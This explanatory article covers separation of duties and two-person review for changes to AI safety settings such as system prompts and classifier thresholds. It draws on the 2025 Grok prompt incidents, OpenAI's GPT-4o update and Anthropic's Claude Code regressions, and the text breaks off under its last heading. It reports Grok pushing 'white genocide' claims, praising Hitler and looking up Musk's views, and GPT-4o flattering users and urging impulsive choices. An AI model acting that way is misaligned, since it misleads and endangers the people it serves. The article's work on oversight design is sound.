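# Separation of duties and two-person review for changes to AI safety configuration

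## What AI safety configuration is, and what separation of duties means

AI safety configuration is the group of settings outside a model's weights that change what a deployed AI system will do or block. The weights are numbers produced by weeks or months of training. The settings are mostly short texts and single numbers, and someone with the right account can edit them in minutes while the system keeps running. They include the system prompt, which gives the model the operator's standing instructions before the user's text. They also include the thresholds of safety classifiers, which are separate models that score inputs or outputs for harm and act when a score reaches the threshold. Other settings are moderation rules, monitoring settings, and feature flags, which turn functions on or off in a running system without new code.

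Separation of duties means dividing a task so that no one person can both make and approve a sensitive change. Accountants and armed forces practised it before anyone applied it to software. Many companies now expect it for payments and code, but are much less consistent about the settings that keep an AI system safe.

### One request through a chatbot

A hypothetical pharmacy chain has a chatbot on its website. A customer asks it, "How many of my sleeping tablets would be dangerous?" The customer might have just found their toddler with the packet, or might be thinking about suicide. The service goes through six steps before replying.

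1. The service's code puts the system prompt in front of the question. The prompt contains an instruction to give dosage information from the package leaflet, and another to offer a crisis line when a customer seems at risk. If someone deletes the second instruction, every later conversation runs without it.
2. The code reads the feature flags. One of them determines whether the chatbot can look up the customer's prescriptions.
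3. An input classifier scores the question for self-harm and returns 0.62. That score comes from the classifier's weights, but the threshold is a setting. At 0.5 the service sends a fixed reply with a crisis number. At 0.8 it passes the question on to the model.
4. The model writes an answer.
5. An output classifier scores the answer against a threshold of its own, and a moderation rule fixes what follows from a high score. The service might withhold the answer, swap in a standard text, queue it for a human moderator or merely attach a label.
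6. The service writes a log entry. Monitoring settings fix how much of the conversation it keeps and which patterns raise an alarm. Loosening them changes no reply at all, but it removes the evidence that something else went wrong.

The fourth step is the only one that depends mainly on the chatbot's own weights, and even there the system prompt steers them. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) argue in *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions* that this steering is weak, because the same instruction can produce different results depending on its phrasing, its formatting or the length of the context, and even models of one family may respond to it differently. A colleague who reads an edit to a system prompt therefore learns what its author wants, but has to run tests to learn what the model will do.

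Systems that act through tools have more such points. Foundry, Microsoft's Azure platform for offering models to businesses, can scan for harm at four of them: the user's input, the action that an agent (a model that can use tools) proposes to send to a tool, the tool's response, and the final output. The customer chooses where to scan for each risk.

### What one changed number can do

Suppose the pharmacy's service receives 1,000 harmful requests and 100,000 harmless ones, and one classifier scores them all. The counts below are invented, but every real classifier involves the same kind of trade-off.

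| Threshold | Harmful requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Share of all blocks that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 900 | 100 | 2,000 | 31% |
| 0.8 | 600 | 400 | 200 | 75% |

Changing the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 lets 300 more harmful requests through and avoids wrongly refusing 1,800 harmless ones. By comparison, suppose months of retraining produced a classifier that cut misses at the old threshold from 100 to 50 without adding any false blocks. Most teams would be pleased with that, but the one-character edit adds six times as many misses as the retraining would remove.

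Whether the edit is bad depends on what the filter is for. It accepts one more miss for every six false blocks it removes, so it makes sense only if a miss does less harm than six false blocks. That may well be true for a filter on rude language but almost certainly isn't for one on suicide. The ratio also depends on the traffic. If harmful requests were ten times rarer and the classifier performed just as before, the same edit would let through 30 more harmful requests and still remove 1,800 false blocks, or one miss for every sixty. The classifier's weights can't determine which ratio is acceptable, so a person has to decide, and it matters whether that person also receives the complaints about false blocks.

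The results will look good to that person afterwards, because wrong refusals fall by 90% and the share of blocks that were correct more than doubles. The 300 extra misses won't show up unless someone samples the traffic that the filter let through.

It is also easy to adjust a filter in the wrong direction, because a higher threshold makes it looser. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, Azure's filters by default block content rated medium or high severity, and a customer who selects "high" blocks only content rated high. Yet in its newer overview, Microsoft labels the "high" setting "most restrictive" and the "low" setting "least restrictive", the reverse of the behaviour listed in the same table. Microsoft makes the same mistake in its configuration advice, which recommends that customers start restrictive by beginning "with higher severity thresholds". An administrator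 who trusted the labels would loosen the violence filter when trying to tighten it.

### Who holds the edit permission

In many products the person who can make such a change works for the customer, not for the company that built the AI. The workplace messaging service Slack gives its customers three settings for the content safety filters on its AI features. "Default" targets prompt attacks, violent language, hate speech, sexual content and illegal activity. "Maximum" adds a block on profiling individual employees, and "None" removes these filters. A workspace owner or admin (on enterprise plans, an organisation owner or admin) picks one from a menu and clicks Save, and the procedure has no step for a second person. Under "None", Slack keeps its other protections running, such as the filter on phishing links and the safety instructions in its own prompts. Slack has reasonable grounds for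 offering the choice, since a security team that searches for information about attacks may well trigger a filter meant for attackers.

On Azure, editing a guardrail (Microsoft's name for a bundle of filter settings) requires the role of Foundry Account Owner or higher. Someone with that role can also assign a different guardrail to a model or agent, and the change takes effect immediately. Every customer may set the thresholds for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm to low, medium or high, and can therefore move from the default to the loosest of these settings without review by Microsoft. Customers need Microsoft's approval only to switch those filters off, wholly or in part, or to set them to annotate, which labels harmful content and lets it through. Only "managed customers" may apply for approval, and as of December 2025 Microsoft was accepting no new ones.

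Any customer can also switch off the detector for jailbreaks, which are messages written to get a model to break its rules. In April 2026, Din (2026) advised a user on Microsoft's help forum who was getting too many false refusals to turn the detector off first, and to apply for an exemption only if the problem continued. This is one person's forum reply, but it is sensible troubleshooting, and safeguards tend to get switched off for sensible reasons like this.

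On Azure, people can change which safety settings apply without editing the model's own settings. An agent's guardrail fully overrides that of the model it runs on, so strict settings on the model don't protect anyone who reaches it through an agent with looser settings. A developer can also name a different guardrail in the header of a single request from an application, and that guardrail replaces the deployment's setting for that request. People who write application code can therefore change the safety configuration too.

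Large customers can use a separate service, Azure Policy, to mandate minimum controls for every model deployment in a subscription. Most users lack permission to create these policies, so an administrator can set the minimum while others configure deployments above it. This is a modest, optional separation of duties.

Microsoft splits the permission differently for its Copilot assistant. An administrator enables a toggle that lets particular employees turn off harmful content protection for a single conversation, for work such as content moderation, investigations or legal review. The protection is on again in every new conversation. Two people take part, but the administrator approves the employee in advance and does not see the individual uses.

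Customers also depend on parts of the system they can't inspect. In January 2026 an Azure customer started a forum thread, *Content Filter Severity Downgrade* (2026), because prompts that the filter had blocked as high-severity violence now passed as low, although nobody on the customer's side had changed the configuration. The customer asked whether Microsoft had changed the classifier and whether a change history was available. A Microsoft moderator closed the case a week later after supplying filter settings that blocked the prompts. This is one anecdote, and no cause was published. The new behaviour may even have been better, since one of the prompts only asked for recent IT news. The request for a change history was still reasonable, because a threshold of 0.8 has meaning only in relation to the classifier that produces the scores.

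### Author, approver, deployer

The author of a change is the person who writes it, such as the engineer who types 0.8 as the pharmacy's threshold. The approver judges the change and can refuse it. The deployer, often an automated pipeline, puts it into the running system. A Slack admin who picks "None" and clicks Save fills all three roles.

Two-person review is a rule that someone other than the author must approve a change before it takes effect. It is the most familiar way to separate duties, but the two terms don't mean quite the same thing. If the pharmacy's engineers always ask a colleague to review a change but any of them could make one alone, they have two-person review as a custom but no separation of duties, because one account still holds all the permissions. Google, by contrast, enforces the second approval in software. A change-advisory board is a committee from outside the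 team that approves the team's changes before release. Its independence is useful, but waiting for its approval adds considerable delay, so a board that meets weekly suits a new product version better than a threshold change needed the same day.

Reviewers need to see what a change would alter, which a menu in an admin page doesn't show them. Configuration-as-code means keeping settings as text in a version-controlled repository (a store that retains every version of every file), so that people can review, test and undo each change. The pharmacy's edit would appear there as one line removed and one line added, under the author's name, with room for a reason. For system prompts, Neumann and colleagues want the documentation to cover versions, change logs, the rationale for each change, deployment settings and the people involved in approving it, along with tests that developers repeat after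 every update. Provenance is a verifiable record of who made a change, who approved it and how it reached production (the live system). A tamper-evident log is a record in which any later edit or deletion can be detected. Provenance and tamper-evident logs make a bad change harder to hide, but they don't prevent it.

None of this helps if an engineer can log in to the production server and change a setting directly. Privileged access management guards against this by restricting, time-limiting and recording the use of accounts that can change production systems. Microsoft applies the same approach to reading sensitive data. Employees who review flagged Azure OpenAI content can access it only from secured workstations, after a team manager approves the request "just in time".

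Break-glass access lets an engineer skip normal approval in an emergency. Using it raises an alert, and somebody reviews its use afterwards. If a chatbot starts recommending lethal doses at three in the morning, for example, the engineer on call shouldn't have to wait for a colleague to wake up and approve a fix. For ordinary changes, the deployer can use a staged rollout, releasing a change to a small share of traffic and widening it only if nothing goes wrong. This limits the damage from a bad change no matter who approved it.

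### Where the idea comes from

The best-known precursor of two-person review is the rule for nuclear weapons. In the late 1950s, according to the encyclopedia entry *Nuclear War, Prevention of Accidental*, the United States began to require two people to act simultaneously to fire any nuclear weapon, so that one deranged officer could not do it alone. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013) stated a wider purpose that included preventing honest mistakes. It required that a lone individual not be able to perform "an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure". A breach could be excused in an emergency that threatened people or the weapon itself, much as with break-glass access, but not for a war-plan exercise.

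The U.S. Air Force required both members of the team to know the safety requirements of the task and to be able to detect a wrong act promptly, so a second person's presence alone was not enough. *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) has since superseded the 2013 text. The rule also has a well-known gap, because it binds the crews but an American president can order a launch alone. Similarly, a company with a powerful chief executive can have two-person review for the people who carry out a decision but no check on the person who makes it.

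Saltzer and Schroeder described the computing version of separation of duties in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), calling it "separation of privilege". They credited Roger Needham with seeing its relevance to computers in 1973, and gave bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons as examples. They argued that if a mechanism needs two keys, its owner can give them to different people, programs or organisations, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust can defeat it. Levchenko's *Principles* (2017) still included the page from their paper for computer-security students.

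Two of their other principles apply to the pharmacy's threshold. Least privilege holds that every user and program should have only the permissions the job requires, which limits the damage an accident can do. Fail-safe defaults is based on the observation that a mechanism that wrongly refuses access is soon noticed, whereas one that wrongly allows it may go unnoticed in normal use. A threshold that is too high makes the second kind of error, so it may go unnoticed.

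David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney set out the business form of separation of duties in a 1987 paper. They argued that military security policy dealt mostly with who could read information, while commercial firms were more concerned with who could alter it. This concern is usually called integrity, which the National Academies explained in 1991 as information and programs changing only in a specified and authorised manner. Clark and Wilson's model lets users change protected data only through vetted programs that keep the data consistent and leave a record, and it bars whoever certifies such a program from running it. In the standard example, purchasing, one clerk places the order, another records the delivery and a third authorises payment, so theft requires collusion. In October 1987, two professional societies and two US government bodies sponsored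 a workshop in response to the paper, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

### Four ways a change goes wrong

A malicious edit is meant to cause harm, as when an employee raises a threshold to let a friend's abusive posts through. A mistaken edit is a well-meant error, as when an administrator picks "high" because it is labelled "most restrictive". Insider risk includes both, because it means harm done by people with legitimate access, whether on purpose or by mistake. A second approver helps against malicious edits even without much expertise, because the author has to recruit or deceive the approver. Approvers help against mistakes only if they can recognise them, which is why the Air Force set its requirement about knowledge of the task.

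The remaining kinds concern the review. A review is bypassed when the rules require it but the change never goes through it. The author might edit the live system directly, approve the change from a second account, or use break-glass access without an emergency. The unauthorised edit to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok in 2025 is an example. The remedy is to block these routes through permissions, because someone will eventually bypass a rule if they can. One incident can also combine kinds, and a mistaken edit that skipped its review is probably the most common accident.

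A review that passed a bad change is harder to deal with. The pharmacy's engineer proposes a threshold of 0.8 and correctly writes that it cuts false blocks by 90 per cent. A colleague reads the one changed line and approves it, and the pipeline deploys it. A third reader of the same line would help little. The approver needed the table's other column, the count of harmful requests that the new threshold misses, and somebody has to run a test to produce it. The record still looks perfect, with an author, an approver, a time and a reason.

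## Three changes to Grok's instructions in 2025

In February 2025 an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed the system prompt of its chatbot Grok without asking anyone. By mid-July, two more changes to Grok's instructions had gone badly wrong. The case is unusually well documented because much of Grok's output is public. People can use Grok as an ordinary chat assistant, but they can also tag @grok under a post on Musk's social network X, and the bot replies publicly.

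### February: one sentence about misinformation

Grok 3 came out on 17 February. Within a week, X users who asked it to name the biggest spreader of misinformation and show its reasoning found an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". A user posting as Wyatt Walls published screenshots, according to VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources*.

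Igor Babuschkin, xAI's cofounder and engineering lead, confirmed that the instruction was real. Fortune (2025) reported that he blamed a former OpenAI employee who had not yet absorbed xAI's culture and had pushed the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation." He wrote that xAI reverted the change as soon as users pointed it out. He also wrote that Musk was not involved, as Czopek (2025) noted in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* Press reports did not say when the edit was made, but Grok 3 had been out for only six days.

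Removing the sentence apparently didn't bring back the old answers. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), tests in April showed that Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI maintained that the prompt was unchanged. The Decoder suspected other controls, such as further training on xAI's servers, but a chatbot that searches the web can also change its answers when the web changes. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone called for more openness about such controls.

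### May: a review that someone got around

At about 3:15 AM Pacific time on 14 May, someone edited the prompt of the Grok bot on X so that it would give a specific response on a political topic. For several hours the bot brought up "white genocide" in South Africa, the unfounded claim that there is an organised campaign to kill white farmers there, whatever people asked it. It did this when they asked about a baseball player's salary, a picture of a dog and how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service. The bot would apologise for going off topic and then return to South Africa. Aric Toler, a reporter at the New York Times, was the first to document the pattern.

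xAI explained itself on Thursday night. It called the edit an "unauthorized modification" and wrote that "our existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented", in words that TechCentral (2025) and Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) both carried. The company named nobody. It also didn't disclose what had happened to the people responsible, as Engadget noted in *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

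In February, xAI said an employee had changed the prompt without asking. In May, it said someone had evaded its review process. If the May explanation is right, review was still a custom that the system did not enforce, because at least one account could add text to the live prompt without a recorded approval. xAI did not explain how the person bypassed review, so it is hard to judge whether the company closed that route.

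Nolan and Smith (2025) reported in *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'* that when some users asked the bot, it told them its creators at xAI had instructed it to accept the claim. When CNBC asked whether someone had programmed it that way, it said no. Neither answer is strong evidence, because a model can sometimes repeat the instructions in front of it but has no access to the record of who wrote them.

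According to Newsday, Jennifer Golbeck, a University of Maryland professor who tested the bot, thought someone had hard-coded the answer and mistakenly made it come up far more often than intended. If she is right, people noticed the edit only because of that mistake. An instruction that affected only questions about South Africa would probably have lasted much longer.

xAI made three promises in response:

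- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change.
- It would add checks so that employees "can't modify the prompt without review".
- It would set up a monitoring team, working around the clock, to handle bad answers that automated systems had missed.

### July: retired instructions come back

In June, Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it, after the bot answered that right-wing violence in America tends to be deadlier. On 4 July he announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Over that holiday weekend, or on the Monday after it (reports differ), xAI published new instructions. In them, xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. It also told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims it could substantiate (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025,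 *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*).

Then, at about 11 PM Pacific on Monday 7 July, xAI updated what it called "an upstream code path" for @grok, presumably code that runs before the model sees its input. By xAI's account, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length, the update unexpectedly brought in old instructions that the company no longer meant to use. The next day Grok wrote that people with surnames like Steinberg keep turning up in extreme left-wing activism, recommended Adolf Hitler to deal with "anti-white hate", and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, which puts the shutdown at about 3 PM Pacific on 8 July.

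To find the cause, xAI ran ablations. In a test of this kind, engineers take parts out of the prompt and check whether the bad replies stop. The company blamed three lines:

- One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- One read "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response."
- One began "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging".

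xAI's explanation was that these lines made Grok put an engaging reply ahead of its core values and follow the earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones. A bot under an antisemitic thread would therefore match the thread when it should have refused. None of the lines mentions Jews or Hitler, and read cold they look like a style guide for a chatty bot.

This explanation may be incomplete. Engadget reported that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting, which fits poorly with the idea that the bot was echoing its users. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* summarises an analysis by the newspaper. It traces the praise of Hitler to the published "politically incorrect" instruction and adds that xAI temporarily rolled that prompt back. xAI's three lines don't include that instruction.

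The timing partly supports xAI's account. On the morning of 8 July, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported complaints that Grok had a conservative slant after the published change and was citing the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Grok's praise of Hitler came after the code update. The retired lines were probably the trigger, but the new ones may have contributed, since both pushed Grok in the same direction and were live together. xAI's evidence doesn't rule this out. Its published account identified the lines it blamed but gave no counts or sample replies, and it didn't report whether removing the "politically incorrect" instruction would also have helped.

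### How May's promises fared

xAI's promise to publish Grok's instructions partly worked. Journalists read the new instructions on GitHub and were writing about them by 7 July, before the worst replies appeared, so the public had some warning. However, Simon Willison, a programmer who follows published system prompts closely, searched the repository's history for the line about offending the politically correct and did not find it. He concluded in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that xAI's manual process for updating the repository was inadequate, and advised the company to update it automatically whenever a new prompt goes live.

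xAI may well have kept its second promise to the letter. It never described the July update as unauthorised, and the promise covered edits to the prompt, while this was a change to code.

xAI did worst on its promise of monitoring. It wrote that it observed the bad replies "on the morning of July 8" and immediately began investigating. If it meant the morning in California, at least three hours passed between the first observation and the shutdown, and the update had already run all night. It is unclear whether the promised team was at work by then. When a bot posts in public, it seems clearly better for the company to switch it off first, if it can, and then look for the sentence that caused the problem.

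### Published prompts and live prompts

A reviewer who reads only the prompt file can completely miss a change like July's. According to *grok-prompts*, a page about the repository on the tracker SourcePulse, the repository holds templates, which are texts with gaps and conditions that other code fills in when a request arrives. The pharmacy's service just put one prompt in front of the question. xAI hasn't published all of its code, but a service like Grok's typically picks a template, fills the gaps with details such as the date and the thread, and then adds more instructions depending on the product and the kind of request.

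If an engineer edits the code that adds those blocks so that it picks up an old one, the template's history shows no change. The edit appears in another file's history, perhaps as one altered function name, and the old instructions may not appear there if they were already in the code. The reviewer would need to see the assembled text. A build system can produce this text for a few dozen sample requests before and after every code change and show the reviewer the difference. With this check, all three lines should have appeared as additions in July, whichever file had caused them.

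Outsiders have a harder time checking the live prompt, because a manually copied file carries no cryptographic proof that it matches. In July 2025 a user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version, refused to reveal its system prompt. Willison first took this as a retreat from openness, then added that it might be a display bug, and then that the model might only have found the regular Grok 4 prompt by searching. He couldn't tell from outside which explanation was right.

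Even so, xAI publishes more than most of its rivals. Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025), a November assessment by a non-profit that works on AI risk, found prompts in the repository for Grok 3, Grok 4, the X bot and the Explain feature, along with the text xAI adds before outside developers' requests. Anthropic published the prompts for its Claude apps, but not for developer access, and left out the descriptions of the model's tools. The institute found no such transparency at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. Publishing an incomplete prompt exposes a company to embarrassment that these others avoid, and it would be perverse if the July episode led xAI to stop.

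The repository was still public a year after xAI created it, but prompts are only some of the settings. In July 2026 the researcher Tinh Dang reported that Grok Build, xAI's coding tool, was uploading users' entire code repositories to the company's cloud storage even when they had switched off the option to help improve the model. xAI stopped the uploads later the same day by changing a setting on its servers. The quick fix was welcome, but it also showed that one server setting, which no user could inspect, decided whether people's private code left their machines.

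### Which change a second approver would have stopped

A second approver would probably have stopped the February change. By Babuschkin's account, the employee who made it asked nobody. The instruction was one plain sentence that named the company's owner, so an approver could have seen the problem without tests or expertise. But the employee thought the change would help, and a colleague might have agreed.

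xAI already had a review rule in May, so another rule would have added nothing. It needed permissions that blocked any change to the live prompt without a recorded approval. An approver who read an instruction to raise one political claim would very likely have questioned it, even at 3:15 in the morning. A staged rollout would also have helped, because off-topic replies about South Africa are obvious even in a small sample of traffic.

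No one outside xAI can be as confident about July, because the company has not published whether anyone reviewed the code update. A second engineer could easily have read and approved it, since the damage came from text that the update pulled in from elsewhere. Even an approver who saw the three lines might have let them through. The useful check would have been to have the bot reply to a set of hostile threads before and after the update and compare the replies.

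### When the owner may want the change

Separation of duties and two-person review depend on the approver being free to refuse a change. At xAI the approvers work for Musk, who has strong public views on how Grok should answer.

The evidence of Musk's involvement differs between the incidents. In February the instruction protected him, and Babuschkin denied that he was involved. In May, Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide* suggested that he might be responsible. The day before the edit, he had shared a post claiming that rows of white crosses each marked a murdered white farmer, and Grok had corrected the claim for users who asked. Gizmodo also said that it had no proof, and that employees might have seen Grok correct their boss and changed it to favour him. DiResta, in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, pointed out that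 Musk had not directly acknowledged the episode, while Google had paused its Gemini image feature and apologised when that went wrong in 2024. All of this evidence is circumstantial, and Musk's silence is only weak evidence that he was involved.

Musk's influence on the authorised changes is much better documented. WUSF (2025) reported that when Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to low fertility rates, a concern of his. The New York Times tested the wider pattern with 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Its reporters put the questions to Grok through xAI's developer interface, using system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. By the 11 July prompt, the answers to more than half the questions had moved to the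 right, mainly on government and the economy, while Grok still leaned left on social issues such as abortion. A business version of Grok that runs without these prompts gave much more neutral answers. This is decent evidence that the instructions caused the shift, although the test covered only prompts xAI had published.

An owner is entitled to an editorial line, as newspaper proprietors are, so an approver who passes a "politically incorrect" chatbot because the owner wants one hasn't failed at the job. Review still has some use in that case, because the approver can test whether the change also produces anything the owner didn't ask for, such as praise of Hitler, and the record can show who requested it. The February instruction, however, would have been wrong with any number of approvals, because it hid criticism of the owner from people who had asked a direct question, in a product that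 Musk advertised as truth-seeking.

An approver whom the owner can dismiss will usually approve what the owner wants, and two-person review inside the company can't fix that. The most it can do is give the owner no account that can edit the live prompt, so that he has to ask an employee, who leaves a record. In May, xAI promised that "employees" would be unable to skip review, but it didn't mention the owner. A stronger arrangement would give someone the owner can't remove a veto over a short list of changes, such as those that loosen rules on hate speech or conceal information about the company. None of the remedies that xAI announced in May or July did this.

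The owner can also influence Grok without an edit to its instructions. After Grok 4's release on 9 July, users found that it sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. xAI said the model had inferred that it should align itself with the company or Musk. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that xAI's fix was a published instruction that answers must come from Grok's own analysis, not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. In November 2025, around the release of Grok 4.1, users found the chatbot praising Musk extravagantly and ranking him as "the world's top human".

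## OpenAI's GPT-4o update and Anthropic's Claude Code prompt: changes that passed review and still went wrong

OpenAI and Anthropic have been more open than xAI about how faulty changes got through their checks. At both companies, authorized people made the changes, the changes went through the usual checks, and the tests mostly looked fine, so stricter permissions would not have helped.

### A model update that OpenAI handled as routine

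In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and ChatGPT began to flatter people. When one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea had potential. It also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to make impulsive decisions. OpenAI acknowledged that this was a safety concern, particularly for mental health.

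This was a model update, not an edit to a setting. OpenAI put GPT-4o through new post-training, the stage at which a developer adjusts the weights of an already trained model to shape its answers. But it handled the update as a routine one. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company expected the change to be "fairly subtle", so it made no proactive announcement and put too little detail in the release notes. Even so, the update went through more checks than most changes to a setting probably do:

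1. In offline evaluations, OpenAI ran the candidate model on fixed sets of questions about maths, coding, chat and personality.
2. Expert testers spent time talking to it, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks".
3. Safety evaluations looked mainly for harm that a malicious user could do with the model, and also covered its answers on subjects such as suicide and health. Models that might be at the frontier get further tests for severe risks.
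4. In a small A/B test, some users got the new version, and OpenAI compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users.

OpenAI describes only the safety evaluations as able to block a launch. It had tests for other kinds of misbehaviour, such as hallucination and deception, but used them mostly to track progress.

The offline results generally looked good, and the A/B users seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the deployment tests measured sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), although OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it. The people deciding therefore had only the testers' vague objection to weigh against the good results, and they launched the update. OpenAI later called this "the wrong call". It probably looked more reasonable at the time, because testers who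 spend days with a new model will often find something odd about it. OpenAI hasn't published how many earlier updates felt off to testers and turned out fine.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, give a harsher account, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four employees told them that people in the A/B test were more likely to return to the new version daily, a measure that had become important to the product team. Three told them that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy before the launch. OpenAI wrote in its post that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. Both accounts could be true if the testers discussed the problem in a chat channel and nobody entered it in the launch review. In that case,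 the testers were reviewing the model without a veto or a proper place to record objections.

In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to giving short-term feedback too much weight. In its second post, it also blamed several changes that had each looked good in separate tests. In this kind of training, the developer's system scores the model's answers on several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original signals score an honest answer 0.20 above a flattering one. A new signal that favours flattery by 0.15 leaves the honest answer ahead, and so does another that favours it by 0.10, but together they put the flattering answer ahead by 0.05. A team that tests each change separately will pass both, and a test of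 the combination will reveal the problem only if it measures flattery.

### The emergency edit and the rollback

OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday it edited ChatGPT's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback to an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The prompt was useful because OpenAI could change it faster than it could safely replace the weights.

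The edit also let outsiders guess at the cause. Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, published passages from both prompts, which someone else had extracted from ChatGPT. The old prompt included the instruction "Try to match the user's vibe". The new one told the model to be direct and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Willison concluded that the old prompt had caused the trouble. This was a natural reading, because an OpenAI employee had just written that the company launched with a system message that had unintended effects. OpenAI later told people that the vibe instruction was not the cause, and other observers pointed out that it had been in the prompt for much longer. Two months later, xAI blamed some of Grok's worst replies on a very similar instruction to reflect the tone of a post. If both companies are right, nearly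 the same instruction was harmful in Grok but not in ChatGPT.

Rolling back did not fully solve the problem either. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI returned to a late-March version, known internally as GG, which was also sycophantic. OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding. Tests that compare a change only with the previous version can't detect a fault that both versions share.

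OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems, including hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if A/B results look good and the only evidence of a problem is proxy measurements or testers' impressions. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the deployment process and planned an optional "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try some updates early. The new rule gives testers' objections formal weight, but it will hold back some updates that "feel off" and are in fact fine. Outsiders can't easily tell how often the company has used it.

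### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which edits and runs code on a user's instructions. In March and April 2026, users complained that it had become worse. On 23 April, Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

| Change | Live in 2026 | Models affected | What checks showed before release |
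|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Slightly worse results, much less delay |
| Old reasoning cleared from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | No problem |
| Word limits added to the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | No regression |

Reasoning effort determines how long the model thinks before it acts. At high effort, Claude Code sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen, so Anthropic lowered the default and explained why in a message inside the product. Users could raise the setting with a command, but most kept the default. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* concludes that Anthropic's internal tests caught none of the three issues. That seems unfair in this case, because the tests had measured the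 loss of quality. Anthropic accepted that loss and misjudged how much its users would mind.

The second change contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can use it to see why it made each edit. When a session had been idle for more than an hour, Anthropic wanted to clear the old reasoning once, to make the session cheaper to resume. The code instead cleared it on every later turn, keeping only the latest block, so the model kept working without access to its earlier reasoning. The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and trials by Anthropic's staff. Anthropic called stale sessions a corner case, but Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 such sessions open on his machine and estimated that he spent more time in them than in new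 ones.

After it found the bug, Anthropic ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty changes again. The reviewer caught the bug when it used Opus 4.7 and had access to all the relevant code repositories, but not when it used Opus 4.6. This is encouraging but limited evidence for AI reviewers, because Anthropic tested a single bug it already knew about and didn't publish how often Opus 4.7 raises false alarms on sound code. Anthropic is sensibly giving its reviewer access to more repositories.

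The third change added two sentences to the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tends to be wordy, so Anthropic told it to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words "unless the task requires more detail". Several weeks of internal testing showed no regression. During the investigation Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, and one of them showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the limits in the next release. It had noted beforehand that being wordy makes Opus 4.7 smarter on hard problems, which was a clue that the limits could hurt performance.

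### Why the changes hid one another

The first two changes were live together for twelve days, but they affected users differently. People who worked in short sessions got only the lower effort, while people who had set effort back to high but often left sessions overnight got only the bug. When Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April, people with stale sessions would still have found Claude Code forgetful for another three days, so the fix could easily have seemed not to work.

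Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displays the model's thinking and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the version customers used. The word limits also shipped on the same day as Opus 4.7, so anyone who compared Claude Code before and after that day was also comparing two models.

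### Removing one line at a time

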